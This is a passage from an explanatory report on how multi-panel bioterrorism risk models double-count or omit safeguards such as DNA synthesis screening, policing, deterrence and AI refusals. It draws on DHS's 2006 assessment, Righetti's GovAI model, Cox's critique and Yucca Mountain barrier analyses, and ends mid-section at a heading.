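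*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) gives the most quotable numbers, but they are goals for 2030, set by the writers' non-profit, Sentinel Bio. The goals are that more than 80% of providers screen both orders and customers, and that 90% correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. Multiplying these figures to conclude that screening stops 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of attempts, and so setting q at 0.28, would treat goals as measurements. It would also assume that attackers spread their orders evenly over companies, that the share of companies that pass a test equals the share of orders they catch, and that every identified order is refused.

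Tests of screening software are more informative, but they go out of date. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes a study published in *Science* in October 2025, in which some AI-redesigned sequences got past suppliers' software in computer-based tests. The researchers did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and screening companies had released fixes before the paper appeared. A panel that lowered its opinion of screening because of that study would be judging software that suppliers may since have updated. The new American policy may produce better figures, because NIST will test both the screening systems and the suppliers.

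### When refusals protect screening

An AI model may weaken DNA synthesis screening by giving attackers advice. If the model refuses, screening stays as strong as before. That benefit depends on both the refusal and the screening, so the AI panel and the DNA-supply panel can both count it.

Suppose screening has a q of 0.5 against attackers without AI advice and 0.8 against those who have it. All the attackers ask an AI model for advice, and refusals let 30% of them have it. The share who get past screening is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.59. Without refusals it would be 0.8, so refusals are worth a factor of 0.59/0.8, or 0.74, at this step. (Refusing help with laboratory work is a separate benefit, which belongs at another node.)

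| AI panel's credit for protecting screening | DNA-supply panel's credit for screening | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 0.8, assuming attackers have AI advice | 0.59 | Correct |
| 1 | 0.59, allowing for refusals | 0.59 | Correct |
| 0.74 | 0.59, allowing for refusals | 0.44 | Refusals counted twice |
| 0.74 | 0.5, assuming no AI advice | 0.37 | Refusals credited for preventing a loss that the model never included |
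| 1 | 0.5, assuming no AI advice | 0.5 | Weakening of screening omitted |
| 1 | 0.8, assuming attackers have AI advice | 0.8 | Refusals omitted |

The mistake in the fourth row may be the easiest to make, because each panel answers sensibly from its own experience. The DNA suppliers report how screening performs against the customers they know, and the AI evaluators report that their model refuses to undermine it. Both 0.44 and 0.37 are lower than 0.5, which would mean attackers do worse when some of them have AI advice than when none do. An integrator who has asked for the figure without AI can spot this inconsistency.

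Refusals also have no value at this step unless suppliers screen orders. Without screening, every attacker would get the DNA with or without advice from the AI. The value of each safeguard therefore depends on whether the other is in place.

The correct figure of 0.59 is an average over all attackers, so a model restricted to the AI-assisted route needs a different one. If the 30% who get laboratory help past the refusals are the same people who get advice about screening, q is 0.8 for all of them. The share who get both the help and the DNA is then 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24. Using the average instead gives 0.3 × 0.59, or 0.18, which is about a quarter too low. The 0.3 already includes the full effect of refusals on this route, so neither panel should count them again at the materials node.

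### Today's screening and tomorrow's AI

A DNA-supply panel's figure can be accurate for today's screening but wrong for the scenario in the model. Monrad and colleagues warn that AI systems' growing ability to act on their own may make many current screening protocols inadequate unless they are updated. Gammack also expects AI to make conventional screening less effective.

Suppose a new AI system doubles novices' success in the laboratory and raises the q of screening from 0.5 to 0.8. The risk on that route rises by a factor of 2 × 1.6, or 3.2. If the integrator asks only the virologists for new estimates, the modeled risk rises by a factor of only 2. This is an unusual kind of omission, because the model still includes screening but leaves out the factor of 1.6 from its decline.

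Righetti's AI scenario raises the same question, because its operational coach could help attackers get past DNA screening. He keeps operational success at its baseline values because he has already allowed for the ability of people who get that far. This is plausible, since capable people have less to gain from a coach. But with the invented split used earlier, in which screening lets half of the less expert attackers through (q = 0.5), raising q to 0.8 would increase their operational success from 33% to 53%. His threshold for the coach doesn't resolve this, because it depends on whether experts judge an attack plan "satisfactory", and that rating can't be converted into a chance of getting past a supplier.

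Suppliers will also improve their screening, so the panel should not assume that q rises as AI improves. It needs to know which AI capabilities the scenario includes and which screening updates suppliers will have installed by then. If the AI panel assumes 2028 models and the DNA-supply panel assumes 2026 screening software, their estimates rest on conditions that will probably never occur together.

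## Where do policing and deterrence enter the estimate?

Policing is harder to place in a risk model than DNA screening because it can act at almost any point before the harm. It deters some people from starting, interrupts others during preparation and stops a few at the last moment. The panels that estimate the attempt rate, operational success and release can therefore each have good reason to lower their estimates to account for it. The examples below use invented numbers unless they name a source.

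The invented bioterrorism model at the start gave policing a pass-through probability of 0.4, which panels can split between preparation and release using the chain rule. The 0.4 doesn't include deterrence, because a pass-through probability applies only to attempts, and a deterred person makes none. Suppose that 2.5 people a year would set out if there were no police, instead of the model's 2. The credit for deterrence is then 2 / 2.5, or 0.8, and the total credit for policing is 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.32. The 2 already reflects deterrence, so a terrorism panel that lowered it further to account for the police would count deterrence twice. To estimate the risk without any police, the integrator must divide the end-to-end estimate by 0.32 instead of 0.4.

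### Foiled plots in attack databases

Panels that estimate attempt rates often start from databases of past attacks. What the database counts determines whether a later step should adjust for policing. Suppose 100 plots begin each year, the police stop 60, and 40 go ahead.

| What the database counts | Attempt rate | Later factor for policing | Attacks in the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
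| Only attacks that went ahead | 40 | none | 40 | Correct |
| Only attacks that went ahead | 40 | 0.4 | 16 | Policing counted twice |
| All plots | 100 | 0.4 | 40 | Correct |
| All plots | 100 | none | 100 | Policing omitted |

Real databases usually fall in between. If this one recorded the 40 attacks and half of the foiled plots, it would show 70 cases. The right factor would be 40/70, or 0.57, even though the police let only 40% of plots through. If a counter-terrorism panel knew the true figure and reported 0.4, the model would estimate 28 attacks instead of 40. The panel's figure would be accurate for all plots, but the other panel had counted only the recorded ones.

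Taking the attempt rate and the success rate from the same list avoids this problem, because leaving out failed plots makes the attempt rate too low and the success rate too high by the same factor, and the two errors cancel. Correcting only one rate creates an error. If a terrorism panel learns about the 30 missing plots and raises its attempt rate from 70 to 100, while the other panel keeps its success rate at 0.57, the model predicts 57 attacks instead of 40.

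### GovAI's radicalisation rate

In Righetti's model for GovAI, an attempt means at least a month's work on weaponising a virus, so if the police arrest someone in the third month, that person's work counts as an attempt and then as an operational failure. Only deterrence and very early arrests lower the radicalisation rate.

The evidence for the rate is less clear than its definition. Righetti compares several reference classes (groups of similar events with a known frequency) and expresses the frequency of each as attempts per million people per year.

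| Reference class | Attempts per million people per year | Does it include foiled plots? |
|---|---|---|
| Past attempts to get chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | about 0.01 (science graduates) | Some, if they became public |
| Plots to assassinate US presidents | about 0.1 | Yes, those publicly listed |
| Extreme beliefs, multiplied by the share of believers who turn violent | above 0.00002–0.01 | Depends on how researchers measured violence |
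| Survey of experts and forecasters | below 0.01–100 (science graduates) | Depends on what each person had in mind |

He gave the survey less weight than the other classes and settled on 0.03 for science graduates. That is close to the geometric mean of 0.01 and 0.1, although he doesn't say he calculated it that way.

Righetti uses one list of presidential plots for both nodes. It contains 32 plots since the Second World War, only two of which injured or killed the president. He uses the number of plots as evidence on radicalisation and the 6% success rate as a lower bound on operational success. Because both figures include foiled plots, the success rate can account for policing without counting its effect twice.

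Both nodes also draw on the weapons database, but they use different cases. For radicalisation, Righetti cites 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024, and a colleague's review that found about two science graduates who might have switched to an epidemic agent. For operational success, he uses the 48 attempts by individuals described earlier. A success rate based on those 48 attempts need not hold for the 13 cases, let alone for the two graduates.

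For operational success, Righetti also draws on a general database of terrorist attacks, in which 25% of attacks in Europe and 11% in the United States killed anyone. He treats these figures as something of a lower bound, partly because the police may find it easier to notice someone acquiring explosives than ordinary biological equipment. But in his discussion of radicalisation, he warns that such databases may leave out foiled plots. If so, the 25% covers only attacks that the police had not stopped, and the share of all plots that kill anyone is lower. A panel that used the 25% as a success rate for plots would partly omit the effect of policing.

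Righetti knows that the public record misses attempts. American state and local agencies have no general duty to report ideologically motivated crimes they handle themselves, and police may choose not to publicise a case. For example, about eight public incidents involving ricin, a plant poison, in the United States this century imply a rate of 0.3 a year, but some experts told him that the true "intention rate" was above 10 a year, over 30 times as high.

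If the experts are right, a panel that starts from the public ricin count has already left out most of the people whose plans came to nothing, and a later allowance for arrest would partly exclude them again. Replacing the public count of 0.3 a year with the experts' 10 and leaving the next node unchanged would be just as bad. At the 26% operational success rate that GovAI uses for less expert groups, 10 attempts a year would produce 2.6 successes, more than eight times the number of public incidents of any kind. Many of the missing people may also have given up on their own. The experts' 10 a year counts intentions, which involve less than a month's work, so it isn't a count of attempts in GovAI's sense.

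Concern about hidden plots affects GovAI's rate, although the ricin comparison isn't a direct input. Righetti thinks epidemic terrorism is probably more than ten times rarer than presidential assassination attempts and the other kinds of violence he considered. But he sets the two rates roughly equal because he worries that databases miss many attempts. This in effect raises the rate about tenfold to account for unrecorded plots. Some of those plotters presumably lacked the skill, which the estimate of laboratory success already reflects. If the police stopped the others, the estimate of operational success should be lower than recorded cases suggest. Otherwise, the model omits those arrests.

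### Deterrence through expected failure

Righetti argues that someone is less likely to begin if they expect a year's work for a 1% chance of success than if they expect three months' work for a 20% chance. In his AI scenario, he therefore doubles the radicalisation rate of the two less expert groups. For science graduates, the rate rises from about 0.03 to 0.06 per million.

With the model's central values and 26% operational success for the less expert groups, the annual chance of an epidemic rises from about 0.16% to 1.1%. Without the adjustment to attempt rates, it would rise to only 0.7%, and the estimated uplift would be little more than half as large. A terrorism panel that answered before the AI evaluators reported their results would produce this underestimate even if its answers were correct for the world it was asked to describe.

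In Righetti's simulations, the two factors interact strongly. Raising only science graduates' laboratory success, to 10%, leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising only their radicalisation rate, to 1 per million, leaves them below 33,000. Making both changes raises expected deaths to more than 100,000 a year. He suggests that future work could link the two factors in a formal sub-model.

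The doubling is a judgement, and he applies it unevenly. For people with doctorates, laboratory success doubles to 40% but radicalisation stays at 0.3 per million. In the other two groups, success rises about tenfold and attempts double, which is what would happen if attempts grew with the 0.3 power of the chance of success:

attempt rate ∝ (chance of success)^0.3

On that rule, the rate for people with doctorates would rise by a factor of 2^0.3, from 0.3 to about 0.37 per million. Run in reverse, the rule also gives a rough value for deterrence. Police who let through 40% of attempts would multiply the number of attempts by 0.4^0.3, or 0.76, so their total effect would be a factor of 0.30 instead of 0.4. The only evidence for the exponent is Righetti's guess about AI, and people may respond quite differently to the risk of prison than to the risk of wasting a year in a laboratory.

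Any safeguard that makes failure more likely can deter people in this way, including DNA screening and an AI model's refusals. A terrorism panel can therefore justify lowering the attempt rate for all of these safeguards, but only to account for people who decide not to try. If the panel also removes those who try and fail, the model counts those failures twice, because every later node already accounts for some of them. An expert who is asked "How many serious plots should we expect?" instead of "How many people would start?" could easily give a figure that leaves out the failures.

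Deterrence also depends on what people believe about a safeguard. A safeguard that nobody has heard of stops attempts without discouraging any, while a well-publicised one may discourage people even if it rarely works. The terrorism panel therefore needs to know the safeguard's reputation, and the safeguard panel needs to know its performance. Righetti notes that potential attackers have easier options, such as conventional explosives, so someone deterred from a biological attack may use another method instead. The estimate for biological attacks would then fall by more than the total risk of terrorism.

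### The Homeland Security risk assessment

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) included several separate nodes for policing in its first bioterrorism risk assessment, completed in January 2006, according to the National Academies. At DHS's request, the Academies' research arm, the National Research Council, reviewed the assessment and published a highly critical book, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). Its chapter *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006* describes how the model worked.

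The assessment ranked 28 biological agents, such as anthrax, by the deaths they might cause. It used an event tree, a diagram in which each stage of an attack branches into possible outcomes with their own probabilities. The tree had 17 stages, from the frequency of attacks to detection of the release. At four of them, the authorities had a chance to stop, or "interdict", the plot.

| Interdiction during | What the probability depended on |
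|---|---|
| Acquisition | How often the group attacks, the agent, and how the group acquires it |
| Production and processing | Nothing earlier in the tree |
| Transport and storage | Where production takes place |
| The attack itself | Nothing earlier in the tree |

Four nodes for policing can all be correct if the later figures apply only to groups that escaped the police earlier. But a well-funded organisation had the same probability of interdiction as a small amateur cell, both during production and during the attack.

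The assessment also counted policing at a less obvious place. One stage allowed for terrorists who succeed once and then attack again until the authorities stop them. If λ is the chance of evading interdiction each further time, the expected number of successful attacks is:

1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1 / (1 − λ)

The DHS report used 1 + λ/(1 + λ)² instead. At λ = 0.9 the correct number of attacks is 10, but this formula gives 1.25. After the reviewers pointed out the error, later briefing material gave another formula, which produced 91. The reviewers also doubted that λ would stay the same, since the country's defences would change after any attack that was discovered. A policing panel that saw only the four interdiction nodes would not know that policing also affects this multiplier.

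To get the probabilities, DHS asked a group of experts, most of them from the research contractor Battelle Memorial Institute, to agree on an expected value for each outcome. In a reply to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) adds that intelligence analysts supplied judgements about terrorists' choices. These analysts know about plots that never became public, so they are good judges of how many begin, but they also know how many the authorities stop. If an analyst gave the rate of attacks that get through, the interdiction nodes would count the same police work a second time.

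That error might have had little effect on the published results, because DHS reported each agent's share of the total risk instead of the number of deaths. If two agents have risks of 6 and 4, and a second credit for policing halves both, the risks fall to 3 and 2 but the shares remain 60% and 40%. The chance of interdiction during production and during the attack did not depend on the agent, so counting it twice would have had little effect on the ranking.

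The reviewers disliked these relative figures for much the same reason. A threefold improvement in the country's defences against every agent would not have changed any of the published numbers. DHS answered that its White House customer was satisfied with relative rankings and that it could easily undo the scaling. Anyone who undid it to get an absolute estimate would reintroduce the double count.

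The National Academies reviewers mainly criticised the DHS model for failing to account for attackers who adapt. They argued that the analysis should calculate the probability of a terrorist's choice rather than take it from experts at the start. In the DHS model, a discovery that made an agent far more dangerous would not have changed the probability that terrorists chose it. The reviewers recommended models in which terrorists observe American defences and pursue their own goals. In the draft that DHS saw, they went further and said that nobody should base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected its faults.

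DHS objected that its analysts had already considered terrorists' goals and decisions when they gave their probabilities, and said one member of the review committee had accepted that this was possible. It also argued that the proposed alternative assumed terrorists knew too much, because attackers act on the consequences they expect, which may be far from the real ones, and nobody has data on those expectations. DHS admitted one mathematical mistake, which it said had not affected the results, and pointed out that the committee's interim report had called the method "adequate but incomplete".

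DHS's position is reasonable for current risk, because an experienced analyst can take deterrence into account without modelling it formally. But a single probability doesn't show how the analyst did so, and it can't be adjusted when the defences change. The reviewers' criticism is therefore more serious than DHS's argument when a model has to estimate the effect of a new safeguard.

### Cox's argument against multiplying separate estimates

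Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, criticizes the formula more broadly and argues that methods based on it can misdirect spending on protection. Several American methods for protecting infrastructure used this formula. Threat is the chance of an attempt, vulnerability is the chance that it succeeds, and consequence is the harm if it does. If a separate panel estimates each term, the formula is a small version of the models discussed here.

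Part of the problem is that the factors are correlated. Suppose a warehouse has a guard on half of all nights. Thieves succeed 10% of the time when the guard is there and 90% when he isn't, so the average vulnerability is 50%. If thieves make 0.2 attempts a year, the formula multiplies that by the average vulnerability to get 0.1 thefts a year. But if they come only on unguarded nights, the true figure is 0.18. A second warehouse, with the same number of attempts and a steady vulnerability of 60%, has 0.12 thefts a year. The formula wrongly ranks the second warehouse as riskier than the first.

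The other difficulty is that attackers react to changes in defences. SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* describes Cox's alternative, a two-level model in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and picks the defence that leaves the best result. Suppose thieves attempt one theft a year from two warehouses, each theft costs $100,000, and the owner can afford one of two plans for extra guards.

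| Plan | Chance of success at warehouses A and B | Expected loss if thieves choose at random | Expected loss if thieves choose the easier target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra guards | 50% and 50% | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| All guards at A | 10% and 50% | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| Guards divided between A and B | 30% and 30% | $30,000 | $30,000 |

If we treat the threat as fixed, both plans appear to save $20,000. But if the thieves respond to where the guards are, putting all the guards at A saves nothing. Treating the threat as fixed can also make protection look less useful than it is. If dividing the guards persuaded some thieves to give up, the loss would fall below $30,000.

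Not everyone concluded that the three factors should be dropped. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) found it suitable in principle to frame risk as "a function of" threat, vulnerability and consequence, which does not require multiplying three independent numbers. It also cited Cox when warning that the pitfalls of risk analysis are sometimes minor but can invalidate the results. DHS had asked two risk analysts, Detlof von Winterfeldt and Barry Ezell, to poll their colleagues and review the literature. DHS concluded that using experts' probabilities for terrorist decisions was at worst a matter of scientific debate.

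Multiplying threat by vulnerability gives the right answer if the vulnerability describes the attempts people really make. In the first warehouse example, that vulnerability is 90%, so the correct product is 0.2 × 0.9. The product stops being reliable when someone changes the vulnerability but keeps the old threat estimate. The integrator therefore has to go back to the terrorism panel each time a safeguard changes, even though that panel's node comes first in the model.

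How strongly real attackers respond to safeguards is uncertain. Righetti cites work that describes terrorists as often not very strategic, and research suggesting that COVID-19 did not make biological weapons noticeably more attractive to al-Qaeda or ISIS, though people acting alone may differ. A model in which every attacker finds the best response would therefore exaggerate how much attackers adapt, while a model with a fixed attempt rate leaves out adaptation. If half the thieves in the example knew where the guards were and the rest chose at random, putting all the guards at A would leave an expected loss of $40,000, halfway between the two columns.

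AI risk researchers seldom state which of these they assume. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) finds that pre-release assessments of AI models routinely leave assumptions about attackers implicit. The paper proposes describing attackers by six attributes, including technical skill, money and time horizon. None directly covers how much the prospect of arrest or failure would deter an attacker, so a terrorism panel using the scheme would have to state that assumption separately.

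## How can an analyst find these errors in a finished model?

An analyst who inherits a finished model has each panel's estimates and, with luck, the experts' written reasons for them. The estimates alone don't show which safeguards the experts allowed for, so the analyst has to start with the reasons. The examples below use invented numbers unless they cite a source.

### A table of safeguards and nodes

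The analyst lists the safeguards down the side of a table and the nodes across the top. Two people then read the experts' reasons and fill in the cells independently. They write "credited" if the panel lowered its estimate because of the safeguard, "left out" if the panel said it ignored the safeguard, and "in data" if the panel relied on records collected while the safeguard was working. They enter a dash if the reasons don't mention the safeguard.

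Here is a completed table for the invented bioterrorism model, with one safeguard doubled and one missing.

| Safeguard | Attempts | Help from AI | Materials | Laboratory | Release | Escalation | Times counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | – | credited | – | left out | – | – | 1 |
| DNA screening | – | – | credited | credited | – | – | 2 |
| Policing | left out | – | – | – | left out | – | 0 |
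| Quarantine | – | – | – | – | – | in data | 1 |

The virologists wrote that they pictured an amateur working with whatever DNA the screeners let through, so the model counts screening twice. The terrorism researchers left arrests to the officers who estimated release, but the officers took "release" to begin after the police had missed the plot, so neither panel counted policing. These two errors largely offset each other, as shown earlier, so nobody would suspect them from the total.

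Real written reasons are harder to mark. Murray and colleagues published the reasons behind three steps of a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. For running malicious code, they mention antivirus programs, detection software and security teams too short-staffed to act on alerts. For gaining administrator rights, they mention unpatched software and weak login checks, but no detection software. A reader would mark detection software only at the step of running malicious code. But the expert who reviewed the estimates commented that if attackers were blocked anywhere, it would be at one of these two steps. He may have been allowing for detection when attackers try to gain administrator rights too, even though the written reasons for that step don't mention it.

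Righetti published a selection of reviewers' comments on his GovAI model, and some suggest overlaps between nodes. One reviewer, discussing escalation, thought that a lone attacker would struggle to spread the virus, although the definition of operational success already includes dispersal. Another thought that the cost of DNA and equipment would limit how much AI could raise the risk, although the first factor counts only people with enough money. These are obstacles rather than safeguards, but the model would count them twice in the same way if the reviewer also lowered the other estimate for the same reason. Righetti published the comments anonymously and separately from the estimates, so a reader can flag a possible overlap but can't check whether any double counting occurred.

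An analyst can use two readers to estimate roughly how many credits both have missed. Suppose one finds eight credits and the other finds six, and four of these are the same. The second reader found half of the first reader's credits, so that reader probably finds about half of all credits. Since the second reader found six, there should be about 12 in total. The two readers found ten between them, which leaves about two that both missed. This assumes that a credit missed by one reader is no harder than average for the other to spot. Both readers will miss credits with vague reasons, however, so the true number is probably higher.

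The table can't show how large a credit is, or whether two credits in one row are a mistake or are correct because the safeguard acts twice. It also has no row for a safeguard that nobody thought to list.

### Asking each panel for a second number

To measure the credits, the analyst goes back to every panel and asks what its number would be if the safeguard did not exist. Dividing the original estimate by the new one gives the credit at that node. The analyst multiplies the credits from all the nodes and compares the product with a separate estimate of q, the safeguard's pass-through probability. The number of times the model has credited the safeguard, k, is:

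k = log(c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ) / log(q)

Suppose three panels give credits of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4 for a safeguard with a q of 0.4. The product is 0.16, which is 0.4 squared, so k is 2 and the model counts the safeguard twice. The third panel credited the safeguard in full. The first two panels' credits multiply to 0.4, so together they credited it in full again. A table of safeguards and nodes would have shown three credits. A k of 1 is correct, and a k of 0 means the model omits the safeguard.

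In the invented bioterrorism model, refusal training has a k of 1, screening a k of 2 and policing a k of 0. The correction for each safeguard is q divided by the product of its credits, which is 0.5/0.25 = 2 for screening and 0.4/1 = 0.4 for policing. Multiplying the mistaken total of 0.00108 epidemics a year by both corrections gives the correct total of 0.000864.

Uncertainty in q makes k uncertain. If q could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5, a product of 0.16 gives a k between 1.5 and 2.6. That still points to double counting, but the method is unreliable for weak safeguards. Suppose q is 0.9 and a panel that credited the safeguard correctly rounds its answers to the nearest 5%. If its second number is 50%, small differences in judgement could make its original 40%, 45% or 50%, giving a k of 2.1, 1 or 0.

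The separate estimate of q must also cover everything the safeguard does. The bank's fraud team described earlier was correctly credited with 0.6, 0.75 and 0.8 at three checks, which multiply to 0.36. An analyst who took q from the first check alone would use 0.6, get a k of 2 and report a double count that doesn't exist.

An analyst can also find an omission where there is none. In the earlier example of skilled and unskilled attackers, a check let through 26% of people, but its correct credits multiply to 0.65 because most of those it stopped would have failed in the laboratory anyway. Comparing 0.65 with 0.26 gives a k of 0.3, which wrongly suggests that the panels mostly forgot the check. The right comparison is with the factor by which the safeguard lowers the chance of an attempt getting through every step, which here is also 0.65. The laboratory panel also has to know that more unskilled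 people would reach its step without the check, or its second number will be wrong.

Experts may also invent a credit after the fact. A virologist who never thought about screening when answering 0.1 might now say 0.2, because the question implies that screening matters. An analyst can check for this by also asking about a safeguard that can't affect the node. For example, epidemiologists could be asked how much bank fraud checks affect the spread of a released virus. If they change their estimate, the question itself is producing some of the credits. It is just as plausible that an expert will stay too close to the first number, which would make a real credit look smaller than it was.

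### Comparing the product with a direct forecast

An analyst can also ask people for the end-to-end estimate directly and compare it with the product of their answers at the nodes. Righetti's eleven reviewers, six subject experts and five superforecasters, gave both the direct estimate and the node answers. The experts received $1,000 each and the superforecasters $400 each, and he advised all of them to spend about five hours on the task.

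After reading an introduction, participants spent about ten minutes making quick estimates of how many people could engineer a virus and how likely an attack was. They then worked through the factors one at a time. An interactive version of the model multiplied their answers and showed them the result. They then gave a final "all things considered" estimate, which could differ from that result. Later they saw a summary of everyone's answers and could revise their own. Righetti also alerted people whose answers contained clear errors or inconsistencies.

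Several reviewers' final estimates differed somewhat from the multiplied result, but Righetti found the model a good approximation. This agreement is only weak evidence that the reviewers counted each safeguard once. They had read his reasoning and saw the product just before giving their final estimates, and both may have pulled their answers towards the model. The quick estimates would make a more independent comparison, though ten minutes is a short time to estimate bioterrorism risk.

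The answers were also too uncertain to reveal a modest error. The reviewers' typical range for the annual chance of an epidemic spanned a factor of about 100, while double counting a safeguard with a q of 0.5 changes the estimate by only a factor of two.

Direct forecasts can also be inconsistent. With AI assistance in the laboratory and in operations, the six subject experts' median estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic tripled from 0.2% to 0.6%, but their median estimate of expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000 a year. Dividing deaths by probability gives 2.5 million deaths per epidemic without the AI and 1.2 million with it, although nothing in the scenario makes the virus less deadly. Any single expert may not have held this view, because the median for each quantity can come from a different person.

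Medians can also create a gap between the product of the step estimates and the direct forecast. Suppose three people estimate the probabilities of two steps as 0.1 and 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.9 and 0.1. The median is 0.5 at both steps, so the product of the medians is 0.25. The three people's individual products are 0.09, 0.25 and 0.09, so the median product is 0.09. The analyst should therefore compare each person's product with that person's direct forecast. When separate panels estimate the steps, this requires the integrator to ask everyone to estimate steps outside their own field.

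Any remaining gap could have many causes. If the product is half the direct forecast, two panels may have credited screening, a later panel may have forgotten to assume success at the earlier steps, the model may lack a route the forecasters had in mind, or the two questions may have covered different events. Righetti found a gap of this size between his own baseline of 0.15% and the 0.3% from a larger forecasting survey, whose results he had not known when he made his estimate. He suggested that part of the difference came from laboratory accidents, which his model leaves out. When errors cancel, as in the table above, there may be no gap.

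Splitting a question into steps may itself make the estimate too low or too high, depending on the steps. Righetti warned his reviewers that multiplying the probabilities of many steps tends to produce figures that are too low, because people may not fully assume that the earlier steps succeeded and may hesitate to give extreme probabilities. If five steps each have a true probability of 95%, the chance of completing all five is 77%, but if people say 85% for each step, the product is 44%. The same caution has the opposite effect on a rare step, since answering 1 in 100 for something that happens 1 time in 1,000 makes the result ten times too high.

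One reviewer lost track of their own views while working through the factors and thought the process would compound any errors. Another raised their estimates by less in one of the AI scenarios to avoid what they called a "double-dip". The smaller increase could prevent a double count or leave out a real effect of AI.

Righetti's survey can't isolate the effect of splitting a question into steps, because every reviewer answered in both forms. Murray and colleagues argue that narrow questions can miss routes an expert would otherwise consider. Like Righetti's warning, this explains why the answers might differ but doesn't measure the difference. An analyst could measure it by randomly giving half the experts the whole question and the other half the steps, with the same written list of safeguards to assume. If the groups' answers still differed by more than chance, different assumptions about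 safeguards would be an unlikely cause.

### Planting errors on purpose

An analyst can also test a model's reviewers. Murray and colleagues tested one reviewer of a cybersecurity model by altering three of the twelve probabilities and rewriting the reasons to match. They warned him that the scenario might contain false values but did not say where.

| Step | Original estimate | Altered estimate | Reviewer's response |
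|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high; perhaps 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting files to steal | 90% | 25% | Not a significant obstacle for attackers |

He objected to all three, and each objection pointed back toward the original. Murray and colleagues conclude that the process works as planned, at least in cybersecurity.

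One reviewer and three errors can't support much of a conclusion. A reviewer with only a 37% chance of catching each error would still catch all three about one time in twenty. The published log covers only the altered steps, so it doesn't show how often he disputed the genuine estimates. If he had objected to nine of the twelve estimates at random, he would have had a 38% chance of including all three false ones. The warning may also have made him more suspicious than usual.

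The test involved wrong numbers, which are easier to spot than a misplaced safeguard. He could see the whole scenario, and one of the errors turned an easy step for the attacker into a hard one. If virologists halve an estimate of 0.1 because of DNA screening, 0.05 is still plausible and has a sensible reason behind it. The virologists would have no grounds for objecting, because the mistake is that another panel also lowered its estimate for screening.

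A test for double counting should therefore target the integrator and the two readers. In a copy of the model, the analyst takes a safeguard that one panel has already credited, adds it to another panel's reasons, and lowers that panel's estimate to match. To plant an omission, the analyst removes the credit for a safeguard and the sentence that explains it. The readers then fill in their tables without knowing how many errors the copy contains.

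Suppose an analyst plants ten errors, and readers find eight of them along with four genuine ones. If genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the readers have found about 80% of those too, so there are about five in total and one remains. But an analyst who plants an error will probably mention the safeguard openly in the reasons given for an estimate, and experts often don't, so this method is likely to underestimate how many genuine errors the readers have missed.

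### Removing one barrier at a time

Engineers studying Yucca Mountain, a proposed nuclear waste repository in Nevada, tested barriers by removing them from a computer model and recalculating the result. Staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its research contractor described one such analysis in *Advisory Committee on Nuclear Waste 133rd Meeting* (2002). Their model estimated the peak average radiation dose over 10,000 years to a person living 20 kilometres away. The barriers included the rock above and below the water table, the waste containers, and a drip shield that keeps water off them.

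Removing only the drip shield raised the dose by 34%, a credit of 0.75. The staff then removed every barrier and put back the drip shield alone, which cut the dose by 63%, a credit of 0.37. The shield looks much less useful in the first calculation, probably because the containers also keep water away from the waste. The staff called this effect "shadowing". Removing the containers raised the dose more than 600-fold, partly because the ordinary calculation assumed that at most 88 of the 8,877 containers were defective from the start, and no others failed from corrosion.

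Some of the NRC results also show how far two barriers overlap. On its own, the rock above the water table cut the dose by 96%, and the rock below it by 94%. If their effects were independent, together they would let through 0.24% of the dose (0.04 × 0.06). In the model they let through about 0.8%, more than three times as much. Multiplying the separate results would therefore overstate the protection, as it would for the AI judges that missed the same dangerous actions.

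An analyst can use the same two calculations to distinguish kinds of relationship that look alike in a finished model. The table below uses the earlier examples in which each of two checks appears to have a q of 0.26.

| How the two checks are related | Credit for one check when the other is in place | Credit for one check on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| They tend to stop the same people | 0.65 | 0.26 |
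| Each works only with the other | 0.26 | 1 |

The drip shield follows the pattern in the second row. But this comparison works only if the model represents how the safeguards affect each other. A model that multiplies fixed numbers always gives a safeguard the same credit in both calculations, so every pair of safeguards looks independent. In a model built by several panels, the analyst has to ask for new estimates with each safeguard missing in turn, and then with both missing.

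Even the Yucca Mountain model left out some interactions. The NRC presenters set the containers to fail at the start but left the physical processes, including the water chemistry, unchanged. The committee's chairman said he wasn't sure what message to take from the results. The presenters called the figures preliminary. *System-Level Performance Assessment of the Proposed Repository at Yucca Mountain* (Mohanty, Codell and colleagues, 2002) gives a fuller account of the work with this computer code.

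The order in which analysts put barriers back can also mislead. If two checks tend to stop the same people, the first one added gets a credit of 0.26 and the second gets 0.65. *Use of One-On Analysis to Evaluate Total System Performance*, written for the US Department of Energy, added Yucca Mountain's barriers one at a time in an arbitrary order, and warns against reading the results as a ranking of their importance. That warning is easy to overlook. Mehta, Lee and colleagues (2002), in *"One-On" Style Performance Analysis*, describe the purpose of their own analysis as evaluating the barriers' relative importance.

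Removing a barrier from the model removes only the credits that the analyst knows about. In the invented bioterrorism model, taking screening out of the materials node doubles the risk, as it should for a safeguard with a q of 0.5. The model appears to pass, but the virologists' extra credit is still hidden in their estimate for laboratory work. If the analyst instead enters every panel's second number, the risk rises fourfold. That would mean screening had been preventing three-quarters of the epidemics, which is impossible if it lets half of attempts through, so at least one panel has credited it too heavily.

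## How far do these errors move the end-to-end estimate?

An accounting error changes the end-to-end estimate most when the safeguard is strong, several panels credit it, and most of the risk has to pass through it. The figures below are invented unless they come from a named source.

### The error factor

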